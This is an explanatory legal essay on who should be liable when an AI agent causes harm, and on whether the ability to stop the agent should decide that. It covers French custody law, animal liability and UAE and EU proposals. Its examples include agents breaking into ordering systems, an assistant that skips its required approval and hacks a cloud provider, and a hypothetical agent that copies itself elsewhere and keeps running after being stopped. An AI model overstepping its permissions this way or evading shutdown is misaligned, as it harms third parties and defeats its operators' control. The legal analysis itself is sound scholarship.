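# Should the ability to interrupt an AI agent determine who is responsible for it?

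## The question, the parties and the basic rules of liability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, accounts and payment services. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers, schedule meetings and buy supplies, and people rarely check every step. An agent cannot pay for the harm it causes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear responsibility. The loss therefore falls either on the victim or on a person or firm connected with the agent. One option is to hold responsible whoever could have stopped the agent.

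Suppose two manufacturers, Firm A and Firm B, use the same purchasing agent from the same supplier. One night, each firm's agent tries to buy a scarce component from a distributor whose stock is all reserved. The agent breaks into the distributor's ordering system and cancels another customer's reservation to free the stock. Each time, that customer, which has no connection to the firm, loses $50,000 because its production line stands idle. Firm A had a working stop, a control that freezes the agent's accounts and shuts down its program, but nobody used it. Firm B had no such control. Which firm should pay?

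Firm B chose to give an agent access to its money with no way of halting it. That looks like a worse decision than Firm A's, and it would be odd if it saved Firm B $50,000. The argument for holding Firm A responsible rather than Firm B is that Firm A could have prevented the loss and let it happen, while nobody at Firm B could have done anything that night. The stranger has lost the same amount in either case and may not care which firm could have stopped its agent.

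Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar case in Australia. A man wanted to join a fully booked exercise class and left it to his AI agent to get him a place. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took a place that someone else had already booked.

### What it means to interrupt an agent, and who can do it

Interruption means fully or partly halting an agent during its task. Interruptibility is the property of an agent and its surroundings that makes an interruption take effect. Corrigibility is a property of the agent alone, its disposition to accept being stopped or corrected without resisting, evading or inviting it.

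An agent can be interruptible without being corrigible because it consists of a model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which turns some of that text into actions. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives the example of an email. The model only produces a request to send it, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Anyone who revokes the program's password blocks the email, whatever the model produces. Conversely, a perfectly corrigible agent may be impossible to interrupt if nobody can reach it before the email goes out.

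Several parties each hold part of this power. The provider develops the model or system and supplies it to others. The operator puts an agent to work and sets its task and permissions, as Firm A and Firm B did. A cloud host rents out the servers that run the agent's program. The user, such as an employee in the purchasing department, gives the agent instructions within the operator's limits. A private person with an AI personal assistant may be both operator and user. In the cases that matter most here, the victim has no contract with any of these parties. They can divide the risk among themselves by contract, but those contracts ordinarily give the victim no enforceable rights.

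The table below draws on Perez's map of the places where someone can halt a running agent. It also draws on the list of what each party controls in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

| Party | What it can typically halt | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's answers to the agent's program | Instructions the model has already issued; any copy of the model that others have downloaded |
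| Operator | The agent's access to a tool or account; the program itself | Retries through another tool or route |
| Cloud host | The server on which the program runs | The same program, started again on another server |
| User | Steps that need the user's approval; the whole task, if the operator supplied a control for that | Steps that need no approval |
| Victim | The agent's access to the victim's own systems, if the victim notices it | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

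None of the parties in the table can be sure of halting everything. Stopping the agent at any of these points also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments and changing records. If Firm A's night manager had pressed stop a minute after the agent cancelled the reservation, the stranger would still have needed someone to restore it.

### Four existing rules

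Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. Foreseeability is the usual difficulty with agents, but in general only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it happens. IMDA's working group of lawyers discussed a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its operator might not foresee the theft but would foresee that trading can lose money.

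Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Courts have traditionally reserved it for dangerous things and activities, such as the reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine in the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). IMDA's group disagreed about whether AI agents belong in this category. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

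Liability for defective products is strict, which means the producer must pay for damage that a defect causes, however careful the producer was. A new European Union directive applies this rule to AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI mainly when it is part of a physical product, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

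A principal is a person on whose behalf someone else acts. The most familiar example is an employer, who is liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal to apply this rule to AI agents by analogy, with strict liability and possibly several principals for one agent.

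English law does not seem to make the user of an AI system liable for its acts in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of the law by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises its reasoning: an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee is also liable, and an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Some duties, however, stay with their holder whoever performs them, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital had not been careless in using the system.

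The word "agent" is therefore misleading here. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds a deeper objection to the analogy. A principal's liability traditionally rests on control over the agent, and the autonomy that makes an AI agent useful weakens that control. *Acting with AI* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same body of law. It bases liability for fault on the control test and reserves strict and product liability for cases in which the AI was a mere tool. American courts have little guidance so far. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that few US laws or rulings mention AI agents explicitly.

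### Four roles for the ability to interrupt

None of these rules depends on whether the defendant had a way to stop the agent. The ability to interrupt could still matter legally in at least four ways, and they give different answers for Firm A and Firm B.

1. It defines who is liable. This is the interruption test: a person is responsible for an agent's harm if, and only if, they could have interrupted it. Firm A pays and Firm B does not.
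2. Having it is a duty. Firm B has broken the duty and Firm A has met it. Whether Firm B must also compensate the stranger depends on the wording of the duty and on whether a stop would have prevented the loss.
3. Failing to use it is evidence of fault. Firm A looks careless if someone there saw the agent going wrong and had time to act. The stranger cannot accuse Firm B of ignoring a stop it never had, but can argue that running the agent without one was careless in itself.
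4. It is irrelevant. Under a strict rule for operators both firms pay, whatever controls they had installed.

English law, as the taskforce describes it, comes closest to the third. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and much depends on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised. Liability for misuse by a bad actor is unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant "had the power to prevent the misuse but failed to do so", according to the statement as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. That failure counts only if the defendant should have acted, so the power to prevent misuse is not enough on its own. Likewise, a victim who was using the AI may receive lower damages if they failed to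 intervene when errors first appeared.

The think tank interface offers a less strict version of the first role, sorting agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, liability stays largely with the user. It moves towards developers and providers as the user's control declines. This approach always assigns liability to someone, and it treats control as a matter of degree, whereas the interruption test sets a threshold.

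The fourth role also has critics. Some members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability treats firms that invested in testing and guardrails the same as firms that did not. Others replied that being careful should not by itself exempt a firm from liability, since careful firms also knew that agents are unpredictable.

These roles can largely be combined. A legislature could require every operator to have a stop mechanism, treat failure to use it as evidence of negligence, and make operators strictly liable for certain high-risk uses. The "only if" in the interruption test conflicts with the rest because it removes Firm B from the list of possible defendants, whereas the test without those words would just add Firm A.

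### Three meanings of "could have stopped it"

The phrase "could have interrupted" covers three different facts: that there was a way to stop the agent, that someone could have used it in time, and that this person was entitled to use it. People often treat these as one fact, and a rule that does the same gives unstable results.

If the only employee with the password to Firm A's stop was asleep, nobody could have used it before the damage. IMDA's working group built its main hypothetical around a similar gap between having a check and being able to use it. A woman called Alice tells her assistant to ask permission before any high-impact action. At midnight it cannot reach a document it needs to book a class, so it hacks the cloud company that stores the document. Its written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would have consulted Alice, but went ahead because she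 would be asleep and the class might fill up. Speed can have the same effect when everyone is awake. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

A person may be present in time to stop an agent but lack permission to do so. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. A cloud host, by contrast, can have the technical power to shut down a customer's server but perhaps no contractual right to do so on suspicion. Letting everyone stop every agent is not the answer either. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

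Perez provides some evidence on how often each element is missing. He had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of those cases, and possible but absent in the other 632. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of the 632 and technology in 126.

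The first of those two figures depends on Perez's convention of coding deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law. For autonomous systems the balance reverses, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. The sample is too small to give a general rate for purchasing agents, especially since 23 of the 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. Still, it suggests that a court deciding whether someone "could have" stopped an agent will often need to ask which of the three things was lacking.

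The most defensible version of the interruption test holds a person responsible only if they had a way to stop the agent, could have used it in time and were entitled to use it. This version is fairer to sleeping employees and hesitant cloud hosts, but it holds far fewer people responsible, and Firm A may escape responsibility along with Firm B.

### The case for the interruption test

Even so, the test has attractions. Under it, only people who could have avoided the harm are responsible, which matches a common intuition and fits the aim of deterrence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the human principal accountable for an AI-caused harm "supplies no deterrence" where preventing the harm would have been impracticable. The test's weakness is that its result depends on the moment at which it is applied. Nobody at Firm B could have prevented the loss on the night, but the firm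 could have prevented it the month before, by installing a stop or by giving the agent narrower permissions.

The test could also make it easier to identify a defendant. Tracing harm through a model, a program, several tools and a user's instructions is slow and expensive, and some of IMDA's members doubted that a claimant could do it at all. It is much easier to prove who held which password. The test works best when one party has sole control over stopping the agent. When several parties each control part of the stop, all of them may count as responsible or, on the stricter reading, none. Escalators illustrate a further difficulty because anyone standing nearby may press the emergency button. Perez observes that when everyone present can stop the machine, it may be impossible afterwards to trace responsibility to any one of them.

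Finally, the test puts the cost on someone able to act. A firm that will have to pay for its agent's damage has a reason to watch the agent and stop it early, whereas charging a party with no power over the agent does nothing to prevent the next incident. This argument applies only if the firm already has a way to stop the agent, and under such a rule it might choose not to have one. French courts have long applied a related rule, custody, which makes whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing liable for the damage it causes.

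## French custody law: the stolen car of 1941 applied to an AI agent

The French Civil Code makes people liable for the damage they do themselves and for damage done by "things in one's custody", as French Business Law's *Article 1242 of the French Civil Code* translates it. The code does not define custody. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read the phrase as only an introduction to the rules that followed, on animals and collapsing buildings, so anyone hurt by another kind of object had to prove that somebody was at fault. The courts turned the phrase into a general rule in three decisions between 1896 and 1941. In the last of them, the owner of a car escaped liability because a thief had taken the car.

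### A boiler, a lorry and a stolen car

The earliest of the three cases, *Teffaine*, concerned a boiler that exploded and killed a mechanic. Delebecque explains in *La responsabilité du fait des choses* that injured workers at the time had great trouble proving that an employer had been careless. On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, applied the custody clause instead and held the boiler's owner liable. The owner was liable even if the builder had done bad work or nobody could have seen the defect. An 1898 statute removed workplace accidents from this part of the law, but the new reading of the clause survived.

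The next case arose from a lorry that seriously injured a pedestrian. Until then, a custodian could still escape liability by proving that they had not been at fault. In *Jand'heur*, on 13 February 1930, the court's joint chambers removed that defence and required the custodian to prove an outside cause instead. *Custodian's Liability* (2012), in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, counts this as the second step towards liability without fault. According to mafr.fr's *Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur*, the practical reason was that fault became very hard to prove once machines were causing so much of the damage. The court also refused to distinguish between things guided by a human hand and things that moved by themselves, which makes the rule easier to apply to an AI agent.

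In both cases the judges could leave custody undefined, because the owner of the thing was clearly also the person in charge of it. In the Franck case, a doctor had lent his car to his under-age son, who parked it in the street. A thief drove it away and ran someone over, and nobody ever found him. The victim's relatives sued the doctor. On 2 December 1941 the joint chambers held that Dr Franck no longer had custody of the car, because he had been deprived of its use, direction and control.

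mafr.fr's *Cbres Réunies, 2 décembre 1941, Franck* explains what changed. Custody became a question of fact, and ownership became mere evidence of it. The note also calls the decision harsh, since the family of a dead man received nothing. Geneviève Viney, a leading French scholar of liability, has argued for tying custody more closely to ownership for that reason.

*Franck* is the closest French law comes to the interruption test. The court excused a man who could not have stopped the car, while the thief could have. But Dr Franck had also lost the power to drive the car, decide where it went or take it back, and those powers had passed to the thief. Firm B, the manufacturer that had no way to stop its purchasing agent, is more like the owner of a lorry with no brakes, who still uses it and decides where it goes. The agent was spending the firm's money, for the firm's benefit, on a task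 the firm had set.

### What a claimant has to prove today

*L'I.A et la responsabilité civile* (Leduc, 2025) sets out the present rule and applies it to AI. Fabrice Leduc, an emeritus professor at Tours, wrote it as the French report for a conference of the Association Henri Capitant, an international society of civil lawyers. The custodian has three powers over the thing: use, direction and control. Use means roughly employing the thing for one's own purposes, direction means deciding what it does, and control means being able to supervise it and keep it from doing harm. The custodian is liable, without proof of fault, for damage that results from something abnormal in the thing's state or behaviour.

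A claim can fail because the object was not abnormal. In 2012 a man who tripped over a low concrete wall outside a shop lost his case because the wall was in good repair, white against dark tarmac and easy to see.

Courts presume that the owner is the custodian, and the owner can rebut this by proving that custody passed to someone else. Lending the thing may be enough, unless the owner could still control how the borrower used it. Delebecque lists several owners who remained custodians for that reason: one who hired out a vehicle together with its driver, one who handed a lawnmower to somebody else, and one whose partner used his ladder to climb out of the cellar. A person can also be a custodian without owning the thing. In *Trouillaud (Mme Pierrefitte) v. Auzelle* (2000), the Cour de cassation allowed the rule to apply to a man who had only the right to use a barn, after its roof collapsed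 and damaged the house next door.

Holding a thing does not necessarily give someone custody of it. In 2020 the court rejected gun owners' argument that custody of their weapon had passed to an eleven-year-old who had got hold of it and come to harm with it. The judges found that he had never acquired the powers of direction and control. According to the Conseil national des barreaux, the French national bar council, they relied on the way the owners had stored the gun, which had allowed him to take it. The council notes that this view of custody is less favourable to owners than a purely factual one. On a literal reading of *Franck*, the owners might have won, since only the child could have stopped the gun from going off.

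In a 1984 decision reported in the University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Responsibility for things — Minors*, a French court held a minor liable as custodian without considering whether he could foresee the consequences of what he did. Custody requires power over a thing but no particular understanding of it, so an operator can be the custodian of its agent without knowing how the agent works inside.

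The person at the controls may not be liable, as the wreck of the steamer *Lamoricière* best illustrates. The ship sank off the Balearic Islands in a violent storm in January 1942. It belonged to a private company, but a state body, Transports maritimes de l'Etat, was running it. The captain was the only person who could have changed course. In *Transports maritimes de l'Etat v. Brossette and Bastard* (1951), the Cour de cassation accepted that he had power over what happened on board but held that an employee cannot be the custodian. The state body was the custodian because it had kept the use and control of the ship, and the claim against the owner failed.

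The defences are narrow. Force majeure, an outside event that the custodian could neither foresee nor resist, is a complete defence, and fault on the victim's part reduces the damages. In the shipwreck case, the storm and the bad fuel that the authorities had imposed cut the state's share to one fifth, but Leduc's account of the current law includes no such partial reduction for force majeure. According to the Cour de cassation in *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a custodian must prove both that the damage was impossible to avoid and that an external cause, for which they are not answerable, made it so.

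French courts take the same position on parents. In March 2000, according to an English summary by the University of Texas School of Law, the Cour de cassation overturned a ruling that had excused a couple because their son was living at a medical and teaching centre when he did the damage and they could not have prevented it. The court held that only force majeure or the victim's own fault could excuse the parents. The case is only an analogy, because the code has a separate rule for parents, but the couple were about as unable to interrupt their son that day as Firm B was to interrupt its agent.

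### Structure and behaviour: the exploding oxygen cylinder

A thing can hurt people because of how someone handles it or because of what is inside it. In 1946 the French jurist Berthold Goldman proposed making different custodians responsible for these two risks. Whoever handles the thing would have custody of its behaviour, while the party that knows and determines what is inside it, usually the manufacturer, would keep custody of its structure.

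The courts moved towards this idea on 5 January 1956, in a case about cylinders of compressed oxygen, one of which had exploded during delivery and injured people. The Cour de cassation held that an owner who hands over a thing remains responsible unless the recipient also obtains every possibility of preventing the harm it may do. On a simple reading of *Franck*, the supplier had lost custody because it no longer held the cylinders, but the court told the lower judges to find out whether the party holding them had been able to supervise and control all their elements.

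This condition applies directly to the ability to stop an agent. Suppose the supplier of the purchasing agent kept the only means of stopping it. Firm B would not have received every possibility of preventing the harm, so the supplier would have trouble arguing that custody had passed entirely to its customer. Firm B's inability to stop the agent would count against whoever had failed to pass on the means of doing so, which is almost the reverse of the interruption test.

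The split seems at first to fit AI neatly. The provider would have custody of the structure, meaning the trained model and any safeguards that come with it, while the operator would have custody of the behaviour, which covers the task, the accounts, the permissions and the hours the agent runs unattended. If the model tended to break into systems whenever a task was blocked, the provider would pay. If Firm A had given its agent hacking tools and told it to get the component by any means, Firm A would pay.

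Most real cases would fall between these. A carrier does nothing to the gas in a cylinder, whereas an operator's instructions affect what a model does at every step, and the same instruction may be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. The claimant would have to show whether the model or the instructions produced the break-in. Leduc stresses how hard that is with neural networks, whose path from input to output is obscure even to their designers. A provider that hosts its own model can also change it while the customer is using it, whereas a cylinder manufacturer no longer has access to its cylinders after delivery.

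French courts have largely stopped using the split. They applied it to a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused to apply it to cigarettes in 2003. According to Leduc, an October 2022 decision bars victims from suing producers under the general custody rule. They have to use product liability instead, and the new European directive has added something like custody of structure to it. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software still under its control, including updates and continued learning.

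The directive does not cover the loss of the customer whose production line stood idle, because nobody was injured and nothing was broken. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. The customer might argue that the bar on custody claims against producers should not apply where product liability provides no remedy. That argument is reasonable but would be a risky basis for a lawsuit.

### Has the agent been stolen, or has it escaped?

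Suppose Firm A's agent copies its program to a server the firm doesn't know about and keeps cancelling other people's reservations from there. Agents left their test environment in one of the 2026 incidents, so something like this could happen. Firm A presses stop, but the copy keeps running. Is the firm in the same position as Dr Franck after his car was stolen?

Firm A has a respectable argument that it is no longer the copy's custodian. The court excused the doctor because he had in fact lost power over his car, and Firm A has lost power over the copy just as completely. It cannot use the copy, redirect it or switch it off. It did not choose the new server and gains nothing from what happens there. If the firm remained custodian merely because the agent had once belonged to it, liability would again be based on ownership, eighty-five years after *Franck*. The firm may also have taken every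 precaution anyone could ask of it, including installing a stop that worked on the original.

The thief who took Dr Franck's car acquired all three powers over it and owed the victim's family compensation, even though nobody could find him. But when an agent gets away by itself, nobody takes over, and the agent cannot become its own custodian because it is not a legal person. Applying the stolen-car analogy would thus leave a dangerous thing at large with no custodian, which was not the situation in 1941.

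Article 1243 of the Civil Code makes the owner of an animal, or the person using it at the time, liable for the damage it does, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. The keeper of a runaway bull is therefore liable even though he can no more stop it than Dr Franck could stop his car. Proof that he fenced it in carefully does not excuse him either. In *Montagnier v. Leydon* (October 1885), the Cour de cassation accepted only two defences to such a claim, a chance event or a fault by the victim.

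The reasoning behind the animal rule suits agents well. An animal acts on its own, and its keeper decides whether to have one and how strong to make the fence. Everybody knows that it may escape, and this is one of the main risks of keeping it. An operator that takes on an agent because it can act without supervision is in much the same position. If the agent's escape excused the operator, the operator would be least liable for the worst failure of containment.

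One objection is that Article 1243 is about animals, and judges who extended it to software would be legislating. Another is that a bull can't copy itself and will be caught or die within a few years, whereas a copied agent could go on doing damage indefinitely, in places and on a scale that no insurer could have priced when the operator switched it on. Perhaps an operator should be liable for damage on the first night but not in the tenth year, but French law has no obvious place to draw that line.

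Much depends on how the operator lost control. If an outsider steals the passwords and sets the agent to work on their own tasks, the outsider has the use, direction and control of it, and the case resembles *Franck*. Even then, the operator could still be liable. The Cour suprême du Cameroun oriental's *Arrêt N° 119/P du 8 février 1972* (1972) applied the same article of the code, which Cameroon had inherited from France, to an owner who had lent his car to a friend, whose nephew then took it and had an accident. The court held the owner liable, citing his serious negligence. Under the French ruling on the child and the gun, too, a custodian who leaves a dangerous thing where others can take it may retain custody.

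If the agent escapes through its own actions, an escaped animal is a better comparison than a stolen car. A French court could reach the same result without relying on Article 1243. Firm A was the custodian when the agent began to copy itself, and the copying was the thing's own abnormal behaviour, which is not an external cause. The later damage would follow from an event for which Firm A was already responsible. No French court has decided such a case, however, and a judge who read *Franck* literally could reach the opposite result.

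### A hosted purchasing agent, step by step

In the ordinary case, nothing escapes. Suppose Firm A and Firm B are French companies. Each runs its purchasing program on a rented server, and the program sends its queries to a model on the provider's machines. The customer who lost $50,000 sues under Article 1242.

The claim may well fail on whether the agent is a thing. French law classes AI systems as things rather than persons, but that does not make them things for the purposes of this article. Leduc has no doubt that a robot qualifies, where the AI is part of a physical object, but he reports that French scholars disagree about whether software without a body does.

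Those in favour of applying the rule to AI point out that the courts have rejected every attempt to narrow the word "thing". It covers movable and immovable things, dangerous and harmless ones, and things that move with or without a human hand. Those against reply that the rule was made for physical objects, as the case law on custody and on the "act" of a thing shows. Both official drafts for reforming French liability law, the justice ministry's of 2017 and the Senate's of 2020, would expressly limit the rule to physical things. Leduc concludes that there is "serious doubt" whether it applies to disembodied AI. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument, because the distinctions the courts rejected were all between physical objects.

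The claimant could try to avoid the problem by naming the server as the thing. But the server worked normally, and its custodian is probably the cloud host, who had nothing to do with the purchase. A legislature could settle the point by appointing a custodian for AI systems, as a proposal in the United Arab Emirates would. As French law stands, an operator might be strictly liable when a model drives a forklift into a shelf, but not when the same model breaks into an ordering system.

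**Did it behave abnormally?** Breaking into a distributor's system is clearly abnormal for a purchasing agent. It would be harder to decide about an agent that misjudged demand and bought the wrong quantity, since it may have worked as such systems normally do. Leduc quotes the scholar Samir Mérabet, who observes that even AI built to the highest standards of its field will cause some damage that nobody could have anticipated.

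The employee who typed the request did not have use, direction and control of the agent, for the same reason as the captain of the *Lamoricière*. The cloud host could switch the server off but had no say in what the agent bought. The provider determined how the model responds in general and could probably have cut off access, but it did not choose this task and may not have known about it. The operator has the strongest claim to all three powers, because it put the agent to work for its own business, set the goal and decided which accounts the agent could reach. The usual presumption against the owner is of little help here, because nobody owns the agent as a whole. The provider owns the model, the host owns the machines, and the operator owns the instructions and the money.

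The cases weigh against making custody depend on a working stop, so Firm B's lack of one does not by itself free it from liability. The boiler's owner in 1896 was held liable although he presumably could not have halted the explosion. The 1981 formula excuses a custodian only when the impossibility comes from outside, and Firm B's lack of a stop was its own doing. *Franck* is different because the owner had lost every power over the car to somebody else, whereas Firm B never installed one particular control.

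The power to stop a thing is not enough to make someone its custodian either. The captain had that power but was not the custodian. If it were enough, the cloud host would be the custodian of every program on its servers.

The ability to interrupt an agent does have value as evidence, especially in a dispute about who kept control of a thing after it was handed over. A provider that watches its customers' agents, decides what they may do and can suspend them at any time looks rather like the firm that hired out a vehicle with a driver, whereas one that can only block an account for non-payment looks more like an ordinary seller. The judge would then treat the ability to interrupt as one fact among several, and would want to know what it was for and how much other control the provider had.

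An operator has no defence merely because the agent's behaviour surprised everyone, since that behaviour is not external to the agent. A hacker's attack might be a defence if the operator could neither have foreseen nor resisted it. As attacks on agents become common, operators will find it difficult to show that they could not have foreseen one.

In French product liability law, a victim who could have interrupted an AI system but did not may still recover in full. Leduc discusses a farmer who neglects to switch off his AI irrigation system while it floods his fields. The manufacturer could argue that the farmer was at fault. But the Cour de cassation takes account of a victim's fault only if it helped cause the damage, not if it merely made the damage worse, and Leduc suspects that the farmer's inaction only made it worse.

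If software is a thing, Firm A and Firm B are both liable as custodians. If it is not, neither is liable under Article 1242, and the customer has to prove fault, with the stop as part of the evidence. Leduc expects fault to be hard to prove. He mentions a 2013 case in which Google's search box suggested the word "crook" after an insurance company's name. The court rejected the claim because the suggestion came from a purely automatic process and Google had not intended it. The court was applying the special law on defamation, but its decision shows the sort of argument that operators of agents will make against a fault claim, and that a custody claim would avoid.

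The ability to stop the agent could also matter after the customer has been paid. When several parties are liable for the same damage, French law lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of them, and they then divide it among themselves. They share it equally if none was at fault, but if only one was, that party bears all of it. If a court held both Firm B and its provider liable, the provider could argue that Firm B was careless to run the agent with no way to halt it. If the court agreed and the provider had not been careless itself, the provider would recover everything it had paid from Firm B.

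Leduc's overall assessment is not encouraging for the customer. He regards custody as a fallback behind product liability and the 1985 statute on traffic accidents, which together should cover most physical harm from AI. But disembodied systems mostly cause financial loss and harm to reputation, which product liability excludes. Fault is hard to prove and custody may not apply, so victims of these systems may be worse off than others, which Leduc calls "a real problem". French lawmakers have so far chosen to wait and see whether the existing rules are adequate. If they are not, Leduc thinks the likely remedy is a new strict liability that would apply even when nothing was abnormal but would limit what victims can recover.

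### Belgium, Italy and Quebec

Belgium has codified the sceptics' answer. Under Article 6.16 of the new Civil Code, in force since 2025, the custodian of a tangible thing is liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. The custodian is the person with independent power of direction and control, and the law presumes that this is the owner. A purchasing agent that exists only as software is not tangible, so the claim against Firm A and Firm B would fail at the outset. Even for a robot, the claimant would have to prove a defect, whereas French law would require only abnormal behaviour.

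Article 2051 of the Italian Civil Code is closer to the French rule. It makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody unless they prove a chance event, and its text does not require the thing to be tangible. Italian courts give more weight to time than French ones do. They look for a factual power to supervise the thing and remove dangers it creates, and they have excused road authorities when a driver skidded on oil spilled moments before, since nobody could have cleared it so quickly. An operator whose agent did its damage within seconds would no doubt cite those cases. The answer would be that the agent's conduct, unlike the oil, did not come from a stranger.

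In Quebec, Article 1465 of the Civil Code makes the custodian liable for damage resulting from the "autonomous act" of a thing. The courts developed this concept for objects that move or fail without anyone directly handling them. It could also describe an AI agent, though an operator could argue that an agent following its instructions is not acting autonomously. The larger difference from French law is that a Quebec custodian can avoid liability by proving it was not at fault, a defence that *Jand'heur* abolished. To use this defence, Firm A would need to explain why nobody used the stop, and might succeed if the damage was over before anyone could have noticed. Firm B would need to explain why it let an agent spend its money all night with no stop.

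## Two proposals for an AI custodian: the United Arab Emirates and the European Union

Under French law, it is doubtful whether software can be a thing in someone's custody, and judges must work out who controls an agent that acts by itself. A legislature could answer both questions in advance by naming the custodian. Abdou (2025) proposes this for the United Arab Emirates in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*, and the European Parliament asked for something similar in 2020.

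### The Emirati rule on things that need special care

Mohamed Morsi Abdou, who teaches private law at the University of Kalba, starts from Article 316 of the Emirati civil code of 1985, which covered machines and things that need special care to prevent harm. Whoever controlled such a thing was liable for the damage it did, except for harm that nobody could have averted. The French rule is broader, since it applies even to a low wall. Emirati courts justify the liability with the maxim that the burden accompanies the benefit, so the person who profits from a dangerous thing also pays for its accidents.

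The claimant still has to prove that the thing caused the damage. Zafer Oghli, of the law firm Al Tamimi, describes a fire that spread from an oil company's storehouses to the warehouses next door. The neighbours' insurer claimed more than 40 million dirhams, about $11 million. Forensic laboratories in three emirates could not determine what started the fire, and the claim failed. The oil company did not have to identify an outside cause, because nobody had shown that its oil, buildings or vehicles had caused the fire. Likewise, the stranger who lost $50,000 would have to show that Firm A's agent cancelled the reservation, and Firm A probably holds the best records of what its agent did.

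Abdou sees two obstacles to applying the rule to AI. One is that classical writers on French law limit "things" to physical objects. He replies that Article 316 contains no such limit, and that a general word in a statute keeps its general meaning unless the text restricts it. This is a fair reading of the words, but the drafters of 1985 could hardly have had autonomous software in mind, and a judge could equally conclude that they did not mean to cover it.

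The other obstacle is that custody requires control. In 2016 the Abu Dhabi Court of Cassation defined custody by the same three powers as French law: use, direction and control. Abdou thinks nobody has that kind of actual control over a system that makes its own decisions, so the current rule cannot apply to autonomous AI. He would replace actual custody with legal custody. The law would oblige a particular person to keep the system from harming others, whether or not that person could control it when the harm occurred.

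That person is the operator, by which Abdou means anyone who exploits the system, even if somebody else built it. He holds the operator liable because the system acts independently, and a system whose behaviour is hard to predict needs special care. His example is AI traffic signals that adjust to the traffic. If a sensor suddenly fails and people die, the traffic department is liable, even though no official chose the colour of any light.

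Under this rule, Firm A and Firm B would both pay. Firm B had a duty to keep its agent from doing harm and could choose how to do so. Abdou mentions several American rulings that, as he reads them, placed liability on people who could have foreseen and prevented the harm, but his own rule drops that condition.

Abdou names the operator as the legal custodian, but the supporting argument points to the provider. Abdou compares AI systems to patents and other intellectual property, which people own and control without being able to hold them. The owner may use the system, refuse to use it, sell it or destroy it. These powers mostly belong to the inventor or provider, since a firm that rents access to an agent cannot sell or destroy the model.

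The defences Abdou allows are a larger problem. An operator escapes liability by proving an external cause, and his examples include a manufacturing defect and a programming error. Most harmful behaviour by an agent could be described as one or the other. Abdou's rule would therefore let an Emirati operator blame the builder, which the French boiler owner could not do.

Abdou expects such gaps and would add four things to the liability rule:

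- Every system would carry an identification code, like a car's chassis number, so that victims could find the operator in a public register.
- Operators would have to buy insurance, beginning with high-risk systems.
- A guarantee fund, paid for by operators, would compensate victims when the operator has a defence or the insurance does not cover the loss.
- The operator's liability would have a ceiling, as a shipowner's does, unless the operator caused the harm intentionally.

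The ceiling would help if an agent escaped and kept doing damage for years, because the operator's bill would stop growing. The fund could then pay the victims, if it had enough money.

### The new Emirati code

The UAE Government (2026) announced a new civil code on 1 January 2026, a week after Abdou's article appeared. The new code has applied since 1 June 2026 and repeals the one he relied on. Article 316 now deals with settling a debt with something other than what was owed. The rule on special care has moved to Article 271 of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025) with little change. It still covers machines and things that need special care, does not say that the things must be tangible, and makes an exception for "what cannot be prevented".

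Article 268 is new, according to ATB Legal's comparison of the two codes, *New UAE Civil Code* (2026). The article defines the guardian of a thing as whoever "exercises actual control over it", personally or through somebody else, and presumes that this is the owner. The legislature thus chose the test that Abdou wanted to abandon. A court would now find it harder to adopt legal custody by interpretation, but Article 271 leaves room for special provisions, so a statute on AI could still name the operator.

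Abdou may not need to rely on legal custody, though. Article 269 of the same code makes an animal's guardian liable for what the animal does, so a thing can act independently and still be under someone's actual control. An operator has at least as much control over its agent as a guardian has over an animal. Article 271 may require even less control, because its wording in the UAE Government's Arabic text (2025) is closer to having a thing at one's disposal.

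Firm B probably could not rely on the exception for harm that cannot be prevented, even though nobody there could have stopped the agent that night. In the warehouse case, the courts expected a custodian to prove it could not avert the harm by pointing to an outside event or the victim's own act, and Firm B's lack of a way to stop the agent was neither.

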